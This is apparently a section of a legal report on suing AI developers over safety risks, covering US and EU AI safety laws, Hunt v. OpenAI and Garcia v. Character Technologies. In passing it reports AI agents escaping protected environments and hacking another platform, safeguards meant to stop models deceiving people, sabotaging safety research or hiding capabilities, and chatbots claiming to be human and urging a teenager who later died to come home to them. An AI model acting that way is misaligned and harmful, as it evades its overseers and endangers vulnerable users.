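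Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that harm to "humanity at large" was not particular to the plaintiff and that the link between new American cars and lost beach was speculative. Later decisions have moved closer to his view. *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) confirmed that a procedural right without a concrete interest is not enough to sue, and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) held that Congress can't turn a bare violation of a statute into an injury. Still, if Congress required a safety assessment before a frontier model's release and let affected people sue if none was done, a plaintiff would not have to prove that the assessment would have stopped the release.

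### What the AI safety laws require

No current AI law creates that right. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

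Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they apply safeguards, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of these duties. The European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

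| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Independent audit | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
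| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No, but developers must evaluate their models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The most useful provision for a lawsuit is SB 53's penalty for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty makes the developer's voluntary commitments binding. But the developer writes the framework itself and may weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

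New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban. The amendment that removed it also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York did gain a small regulator, an office within its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements.

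Illinois went furthest in requiring outside checks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate sent to the House, requires an auditor with no financial interest in the developer and gives that auditor unredacted access to all the material the audit reasonably needs. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could see evidence that an outside plaintiff would normally get only through discovery. But the audit tests whether the company followed the statute and its own framework, and the auditor cannot block a model.

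### Who can enforce them

All three states bar private plaintiffs from enforcing their laws. Under SB 53, "only" the Attorney General can sue for its penalties. The RAISE Act expressly denies any private right of action, and the Daily Herald reported that Illinois lawmakers added an amendment to the same effect. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but officials in California and New York "may" review the report and do not have to. These laws therefore give outsiders almost no way to force an agency to act, the way EDF did over DDT. The states also exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests.

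Employees have more power under SB 53. A worker responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if the developer punishes her for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can protect her job while the case continues. Her suit could also bring out documents about the company's safety practices, but this provision would not let the judge change those practices.

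The EU AI Act gives regulators stronger tools, including the Commission's power to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, and a business that builds on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer. Neither kind of complaint entitles anyone to damages.

A less noticed clause of the Act makes it enforceable under the EU's Representative Actions Directive. The Directive lets approved consumer organizations ask national courts to stop breaches that "harm or may harm" consumers collectively, without proving that any consumer has suffered a loss. On paper, this is closer to a citizen suit over catastrophic-risk practices than anything in the three American laws. Nobody appears to have tried it for that purpose, and a court might decide that a developer's risk assessments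 are too remote from consumers' interests.

A private plaintiff in the United States might still use the safety laws indirectly. SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies intact, so a plaintiff could use a company's published framework as evidence that the company was careless. A plaintiff might also try to base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of SB 53 (see the section on the November 2026 suit).

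In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by OpenAI's framework. The model had reached the framework's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required special safeguards for such models to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

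OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law, but it does not appear to have brought a public case against any developer under SB 53, including OpenAI. The Midas Project could not sue under the law itself, so it had no way to question OpenAI's engineers under oath about which safeguards they had used.

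### Attacks on the laws themselves

Developers can sue too. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data used to train their systems. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, and argued that the law violated its freedom of speech by forcing it to speak.

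Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction in March 2026, finding that the company had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The marketing news site PPC Land judged that the free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. California argued that the summaries, like advertising and labels, were commercial speech, which courts let states regulate more freely than other speech.

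In *xAI v. Bonta*, the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, an advocacy group, joined 28 scholars and civil society groups in filing a brief supporting California. They compared the summaries to ingredient labels and noted that xAI had already complied without apparent harm, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The parties were still filing briefs in the summer of 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

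SB 53 might be harder to defend than AB 2013. The lenient test that the advocacy group wants applies to disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. A company's assessment of whether a model might help someone build a weapon is partly opinion, unlike the facts about which data it used. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and other contentious material, because those reports went beyond commercial speech. California could reply that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own framework and that the largest developers had already published theirs.

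The federal government could also pre-empt these laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted.

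An executive order cannot itself displace a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorized. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed such an act, so SB 53 remained in force and the New York and Illinois laws were on course to take effect in January. A less obvious weakness of SB 53 is that it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

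If Congress does act, the effect on injury suits will depend on the law's wording. The pesticide statute that EDF used bars states from adding labelling requirements, but in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) the Supreme Court held that Texas peanut farmers could still sue over a herbicide they said had damaged their crops. A broader clause in an AI law could end such suits along with the state safety laws.

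### Suing over data centres

Environmental statutes already apply to AI companies that own power plants. xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, draws electricity from gas turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights group NAACP gave the company notice under the Clean Air Act in February 2026 and sued in April. According to its complaint, xAI and a subsidiary installed at least 27 turbines without permits that could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Earthjustice, one of the legal groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes.

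Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the regulator's view did not bind her and that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP wants the judge to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

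The case has also become a test of citizen suits. The Justice Department argued that nobody else can sue once regulators have decided not to require permits. It also cited national security, because it relies on a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that runs on the data centre's power (E&E News, *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*). On October 19 Brown held that the department could join the case but could not end it by itself. The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it does have that power (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

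xAI went further and argued that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the President may enforce federal law. Brown rejected that as well, reasoning that the plaintiffs sue in their own names over harm to themselves. If a higher court disagreed, the damage would extend well beyond air pollution. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* notes that the basic logic of the government's position could apply to other environmental statutes. It would also threaten any future AI safety law that Congress enforced through private suits.

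NEPA could apply to a data centre that needs federal land or a federal permit. But in July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to use existing exemptions for data centre projects and to create new ones.

None of these suits can address a model's safety. Under the Clean Air Act, a judge applies emission limits and permit rules regardless of what the electricity is for. The NAACP's lawyers can demand records about turbines, but records of how xAI tests Grok for dangerous capabilities would be irrelevant. An order to switch off 495 megawatts of generation might slow training at Colossus 2 for some months, but xAI could train the same model once it had permits and filters or bought its power elsewhere.

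## Hunt v. OpenAI: a suit over future harm dismissed for lack of standing

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer and AI safety advocate who lives in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court in Honolulu in May 2025. Representing himself, he asked a judge to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. He relied mainly on ordinary tort law because no American state had enacted a law on catastrophic risks from AI. He did not allege that any of OpenAI's products had hurt him.

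### What Hunt wanted

Before suing, Hunt spent two years working with Hawaii legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to make the precautionary principle, the idea of acting before harm appears, part of the state's AI policy. The bills failed early. "I'm at the end of my rope," he wrote in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American.

He described the order he sought as a pause. Under it, OpenAI could return to Hawaii once it had kept an earlier promise to devote 20% of resources to safety research, restored meaningful oversight of the company, followed the approach in its essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, and built safeguards against election manipulation. He also wanted protections for Hawaii's cultural and natural resources. Several of these demands concern catastrophic-risk practices, which few suits against AI companies have challenged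 so directly.

Hunt alleged that OpenAI had released stronger models with fewer safeguards while its leaders warned of extreme risks from AI. The injury he claimed was the resulting risk to Hawaii's professional jobs, tourism, infrastructure, elections, language and culture. To show a personal stake, he cited his knowledge of AI risks and his record of advocacy.

Hunt brought five claims, all under Hawaii law. He alleged that OpenAI's products were defectively designed, that the company had designed them carelessly, and that it had failed to warn users of the dangers. He also called the products a public nuisance. The fifth claim relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which requires the state to conserve natural resources for its people.

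OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit in June. It argued that the product claims failed because Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury, and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

### The order of September 17, 2025

Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025) for lack of standing. Judges usually read complaints generously when plaintiffs represent themselves, but Otake did not do so for Hunt because he is a lawyer.

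Otake began with injury in fact. She quoted eight passages from the complaint and emphasized the tentative word in each, as in the claims that jobs "could" face disruption and that AI "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. She applied the strict "certainly impending" wording of *Clapper*, the surveillance case. Hunt would probably have lost even under the milder "substantial risk" wording, because the quoted passages gave no date or probability for the harm and did not explain how it would reach him. Stronger verbs in the complaint would not have been enough, since a federal judge need not accept a bare prediction as fact. Otake also found the economic and social harms too general to count as concrete.

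She noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks, but this did not help Hunt. In Suffolk County, the admission that DDT harmed wildlife had been enough for a temporary order. That admission concerned damage already under way, whereas OpenAI's leaders had talked about harm that might happen in the future.

The harms were also not particular to Hunt, because he had not shown that they would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. He replied that Hawaii's Supreme Court allows suits by people with technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue. Otake did not decide whether Hunt was right about Hawaii law, because a plaintiff in federal court must meet the stricter federal test.

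Under that test, Hunt's expertise gave him no personal stake. Besides *Sierra Club v. Morton*, Otake cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), an earlier suit that sought to prevent a catastrophe involving computers. Clifford Johnson, a computer specialist, had challenged an alleged government policy of launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. The Ninth Circuit held that his "computer expertise" did not entitle him to sue.

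On redressability, OpenAI argued that its rivals could still offer comparable AI systems in Hawaii, and that Hunt had not alleged that their safeguards were any better. Hunt pointed to OpenAI's "overwhelming market position" and cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where the Supreme Court accepted that a partial remedy for climate change could suffice. Otake agreed with OpenAI, distinguishing *Massachusetts* because Congress had given the plaintiffs there a procedural right, whereas Hunt asserted none.

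That distinction does not fully settle the matter, because the Supreme Court did not accept partial remedies solely because of that right. But the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Hawaii, had already read *Massachusetts* narrowly. In *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013), it held that environmental groups could not sue over Washington State's failure to limit greenhouse gases from five oil refineries. The refineries' share of global emissions was too small for the groups to connect it to their members' injuries.

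Hunt's remedy had other weaknesses, which Otake did not mention. More safety research at OpenAI would not protect an accountant's job from a safe model capable of doing it. A ban limited to Hawaii would have let OpenAI train the same models and sell them everywhere else, and a model that escaped human control in California could still do damage in Hawaii.

### The public trust claim and the political question

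Otake let Hunt rewrite four of his claims, but she dismissed the public trust claim for good. The clause of Hawaii's constitution that he relied on imposes duties on "the State and its political subdivisions", and OpenAI is a private company. Hunt answered that government offices in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but Otake replied that he had not sued any of those offices.

MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) reported that he had also relied on a 2024 settlement. Young people had sued Hawaii's transportation department over climate change, and the state agreed to cut transport emissions. The defendant was a state agency, so the settlement gave little support to a claim against a company.

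OpenAI also argued that regulating AI is a "political question", meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. Hunt replied that Congress had left the matter to the states when it passed the 2025 budget act without a ban on state AI laws, according to MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025). Otake declined to decide the point because she had already dismissed the case and a new complaint might make the argument irrelevant.

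OpenAI or another developer could therefore raise the argument again. In 2009 a federal judge in California accepted a similar argument when she dismissed a climate suit by Kivalina, an Alaskan village, against oil and power companies. Kivalina's shoreline was already eroding, so even a plaintiff with a present injury can lose on this argument. The Ninth Circuit later upheld the dismissal on a different ground.

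### The second attempt

Otake gave Hunt until October 8 to file a second amended complaint. She required him to get permission before adding causes of action or parties, such as OpenAI's rivals or a plaintiff with a stronger injury. He also had to ask again for an emergency order, because his first request had lapsed when he replaced his original complaint in May and he had not filed another.

Hunt filed a new complaint and a new request for an injunction. On October 9 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). A week later, Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported OpenAI's response, which argued that his allegations still concerned potential future harms and that barring one company from Hawaii would not remedy them. There appears to be no published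 ruling on the new complaint or the injunction, so it is unclear whether or how the case ended.

### The "town hall" case

Otake found some support in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a consumer class action against OpenAI and Microsoft over the data the companies used to train AI. The plaintiffs sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and other state laws (Mealey's, *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder*, 2024). Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed their complaint on May 24, 2024.

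Chhabria accepted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society", but he told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". According to ciplawyer.cn (2024), a Chinese legal site, he objected to their "rhetoric and policy grievances" and to more than three pages about copyright in a complaint that made no copyright claim.

Otake described *Cousart* as a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. *Cousart* is weak authority on standing, though, because those remarks concerned the contents of the complaint, not whether the plaintiffs had been injured. The plaintiffs had a more personal grievance than Hunt's, since they said the companies had taken people's data, but they buried it under general warnings about AI. The practical lesson is that lawyers who want to put evidence about catastrophic risk before a judge need to tie each piece of it to a claim.

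### What a stronger suit could fix

Hunt could have avoided the federal standing test by suing in a Hawaii state court, since all five of his claims rested on state law. In *Tax Foundation of Hawaii v. State* (2019), Hawaii's Supreme Court held that standing there is a rule of judicial prudence and does not limit the courts' jurisdiction. Even if OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, that court should normally have sent it back after finding that Hunt lacked standing. The state court might then have given some weight to Hunt's expertise.

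Hunt could have avoided dismissal for lack of standing in state court, but that would not have made him likely to win. A state judge would still have had to decide whether he had a valid claim, and the torts he relied on generally require an injury that has happened or, for an injunction, is imminent. OpenAI could also still have argued that nuisance law does not cover abstract future harm.

Suing several developers together would partly answer the objection about rivals, though foreign developers outside the court's reach could still carry on. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (November 2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies in a California state court to halt frontier development. The objection also matters less when one company's model poses a specific danger, because stopping that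 model removes the danger whatever rivals do.

Choosing a different plaintiff could fix the lack of a personal stake. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe told a California state court that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger from him. Four days after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required almost nothing new of the company. Doe also feared future harm, but she could name the person she feared and explain what he was likely to do.

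In federal court, even an injured plaintiff may be unable to get an order that changes a company's practices. The Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) that a man whom police had choked unconscious could not seek an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that they would probably choke him again. He could still sue for damages. Similarly, someone a chatbot harmed once could seek damages, but she would need evidence that it was likely to harm her again to seek changes to how the company tests its models.

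Suing under a federal statute does not remove this difficulty either. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2024) describes a suit by two news organisations that had published over 400,000 items. They sued under a federal copyright statute over OpenAI's use of their articles, and the judge dismissed their claims for both damages and an injunction for lack of standing. On the injunction, she found no substantial risk that the current ChatGPT would reproduce one of their articles. The plaintiffs failed to establish this risk even though they had lawyers and were suing over their own work.

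The fact that a catastrophe would hurt everyone is less of an obstacle to standing than Otake's order might suggest. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court said that a widely shared harm can support standing if it is concrete, and gave a mass tort as an example. Death in an AI-assisted pandemic would be a concrete injury to each victim, however many there were. A plaintiff who sued beforehand would still have to show that she was likely to suffer that injury and that the defendant's model would probably be the cause. Adding a second defendant or having better credentials would not give her that evidence.

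Smaller incidents might help a plaintiff establish standing. The November complaint opens with AI agents that escaped OpenAI's protected environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. California's attorney general, who can sue on the public's behalf without being a victim, brought a case over the same kind of conduct that month, according to KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Like Hunt, the state pleads public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A private plaintiff in federal court could cite the July hack as evidence that safeguards fail, but unless she was among its victims, she would still need to explain why the next failure was likely to injure her.

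## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia had the personal stake that Hunt lacked. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14, after ten months of using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 she sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, in federal court in Orlando, Florida. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the country to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide.

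Tech Justice Law, a group that brings test cases against technology companies, represented her with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm. Besides damages, she wanted a court order to change how the chatbots worked, according to AEI, a conservative think tank.

### What Garcia alleged

Sewell talked with chatbots that played a teacher and a "licensed" therapist, but mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. His parents took away his phone five days before he died. He found the phone, and in their last exchange the chatbot urged him to come home to it.

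Garcia blamed the app's design. Character Technologies did not confirm users' ages or let users filter out indecent content. It made the characters stutter, say "uhm" and appear to type, and many characters insisted they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for ages 12 and up.

Garcia also sued Google and the founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. They had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, but Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that the founders had left to get around Google's safety rules, and that the deal left Character Technologies "a shell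 of a company". A shell might be unable to pay a large award, which gave her a practical reason to sue Google too.

### The May 2025 ruling

All the defendants moved to dismiss. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motions in her *Order*, issued on May 21, 2025.

| Claim | Main objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | A chatbot is a service, not a product | Allowed for defects in the app, but not for ideas expressed in it |
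| Failure to warn | Garcia had not shown that she usually read warnings | Allowed, because she alleged that a warning would have led her to keep Sewell off the app |
| Negligence | The company had no duty to prevent a suicide | Allowed, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16 | The chats did not simulate sexual activity | Allowed, because neither side had argued the point properly |
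| Deceptive trade practices | The alleged deception had not harmed Sewell | Allowed, because he allegedly believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell got the app's features in return for his fees and data | Allowed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous or aimed at Garcia | Dismissed for good |

The wrongful death claim survived too. Garcia agreed to drop Google's parent company, Alphabet. The founders argued that a Florida court lacked jurisdiction over them. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that question before the founders could raise it again.

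As on any motion to dismiss, Conway took Garcia's allegations as true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether Google knew of any danger. She could have reached different conclusions at summary judgment, and her opinion does not bind any other judge.

### Why the app could be a product

Florida's strict product liability law follows a standard legal treatise whose examples of products are physical things, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have usually refused to extend strict product liability to ideas. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother claimed that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son, and a federal judge in Connecticut held that the game was not a product for the purposes of her claim.

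Courts have been more willing to call something a product when people use it as a tool. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the book's contents were not a product. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might be a product too.

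Conway drew on a 2022 Florida case, *Brookes v. Lyft*. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who argued that the ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app and not in any idea it conveyed. Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. She acknowledged that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

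The law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He would limit product liability to physical goods, and he argues that nobody can describe an app's defects without discussing what the app expresses. He has a point about some of the features Garcia criticized. Conway counted the characters' human mannerisms as design choices, but a stutter in a chatbot's reply is also part of the text. His objection is weaker against the lack of an age check, because a check would happen before the chatbot produced any text.

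The distinction would matter in a suit over a catastrophe. If a model gave someone instructions for making a weapon, a judge following Conway might reject a claim over the instructions because they are information. The victims would do better to sue the developer for omitting a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse or monitoring suspicious accounts.

### Google's role

Conway allowed two theories against Google, one of which was that Google had made a component of a defective product. A supplier can be liable if it takes a substantial part in building its component into the product and the combination causes the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Her allegation that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had already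 made public would not have been enough by itself.

Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which required showing that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially helped with it. To show knowledge, she cited research in which Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words, and she cited Google's computing services as the help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists' use of a service open to everyone. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to one sophisticated customer.

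This part of the ruling is the most directly relevant to frontier AI developers, many of which supply models to other companies. Conway relied on Google's close involvement, so a developer that sells the same access to every customer would have a better defence. Goldman therefore reads too much into the ruling in warning that it could make any developer strictly liable for what others build with its model, and that developers might respond by refusing to let anyone build with their models.

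A more serious concern is that Google's own safety research became evidence against it, so a company could decide that it is legally safer not to study a danger or not to write down the results. California's SB 53 makes that harder for the largest developers by requiring them to assess risks.

### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the entire suit, relying on its users' right to receive speech. Courts had dismissed earlier suits that blamed songs, films and video games for suicides or killings, and the company argued that "the medium makes no difference", as Courthouse News reported.

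Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the U.S. Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But Character Technologies still had to show that a large language model's output is speech, and she found that it had offered only analogies. She cited a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a social media platform lets an AI model decide which posts to remove. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". This left the question open, although Courthouse News reported that she had said the models are not speech.

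Goldman thinks chatbot output is obviously speech, since speech means stringing words together, and that the only real question is who the speaker is. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had overlooked the "inherent expressiveness" of language models. The best argument for protection comes from Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who told Bloomberg Government in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that without it, governments could restrict chatbots' output according to the viewpoint it expressed. A law against chatbots criticizing the president, for example, would be much harder to challenge.

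Garcia's lawyers replied that the First Amendment protects speech, not predictive text, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said the output is not meant to communicate any person's thoughts. Nobody at Character Technologies chose the words that Sewell read. Garcia's lawyers also argued that even if the output were speech, the First Amendment would not protect output that led a teenager to kill himself.

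Courts will probably find it hard to keep denying that chatbots' output is speech, but recognizing it as speech would not necessarily defeat a claim about an app's design. Goldman argued that a missing age check could never be a defect, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one online. About a month after Conway's ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). That law covers only sexual material, but Garcia's complaint was partly about sexual material.

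With FIRE's support, Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. Conway refused in July 2025 (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*), so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Later cases have not settled the question either. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over a chatbot's false statements, including accusations of sexual assault. She applied ordinary defamation law and postponed the novel issues, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a Florida case in which the two sides were still disputing the free speech defence in autumn 2026.

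### Section 230

Technology companies also have a statutory defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a Facebook user defames someone, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. Conway's order does not mention Section 230, but other AI developers are likely to rely on it.

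The defendants' best argument is that a chatbot is a neutral tool whose output depends on what the user types. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, make a similar argument about AI tools that help advertisers write ads. Character Technologies could have added that users create many of its characters by supplying names and descriptions.

The counterargument is that the user's message does not contain the chatbot's answer. Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating the information, and Garcia alleged that user-made characters depended mainly on Character Technologies' programming and training data. Even Reason, a libertarian magazine that considers Section 230 vital to the internet, has published the view that a chatbot is the speaker of its own output. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law to exclude generative AI from Section 230,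 but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025).

A company that uses both defences risks contradicting itself. Its free-speech argument is strongest if the chatbot's words are the company's own expression, but Section 230 protects the company only if the words are somebody else's. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this reasoning to hold that the app's video recommendations were TikTok's own speech and therefore outside Section 230. Goldman suggests that the defendants in *Garcia* emphasized listeners' rights partly to avoid saying who was speaking.

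No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies. Trial judges in northern California have ruled on related uses of AI. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), a judge held that a website keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. Two rulings against Meta suggest that a company may lose protection when its AI rewrites or improves advertisements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), a summary of an article by two of the firm's lawyers, describes courts as increasingly reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases under Section 230 before discovery.

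In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) made Section 230 less useful to defendants even where it applies. Meta had tried to appeal immediately after a judge refused to dismiss social media cases under the statute. The court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so Meta could not appeal yet. Masnick, on Techdirt's *section 230* page, objects that the statute's main value was ending bad cases before they became expensive. Under the ruling, AI developers sued in the western states usually can't delay discovery by appealing a failed Section 230 motion.

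### The settlement

On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court they had reached "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", Dawn reported. The settlement covered Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The court dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

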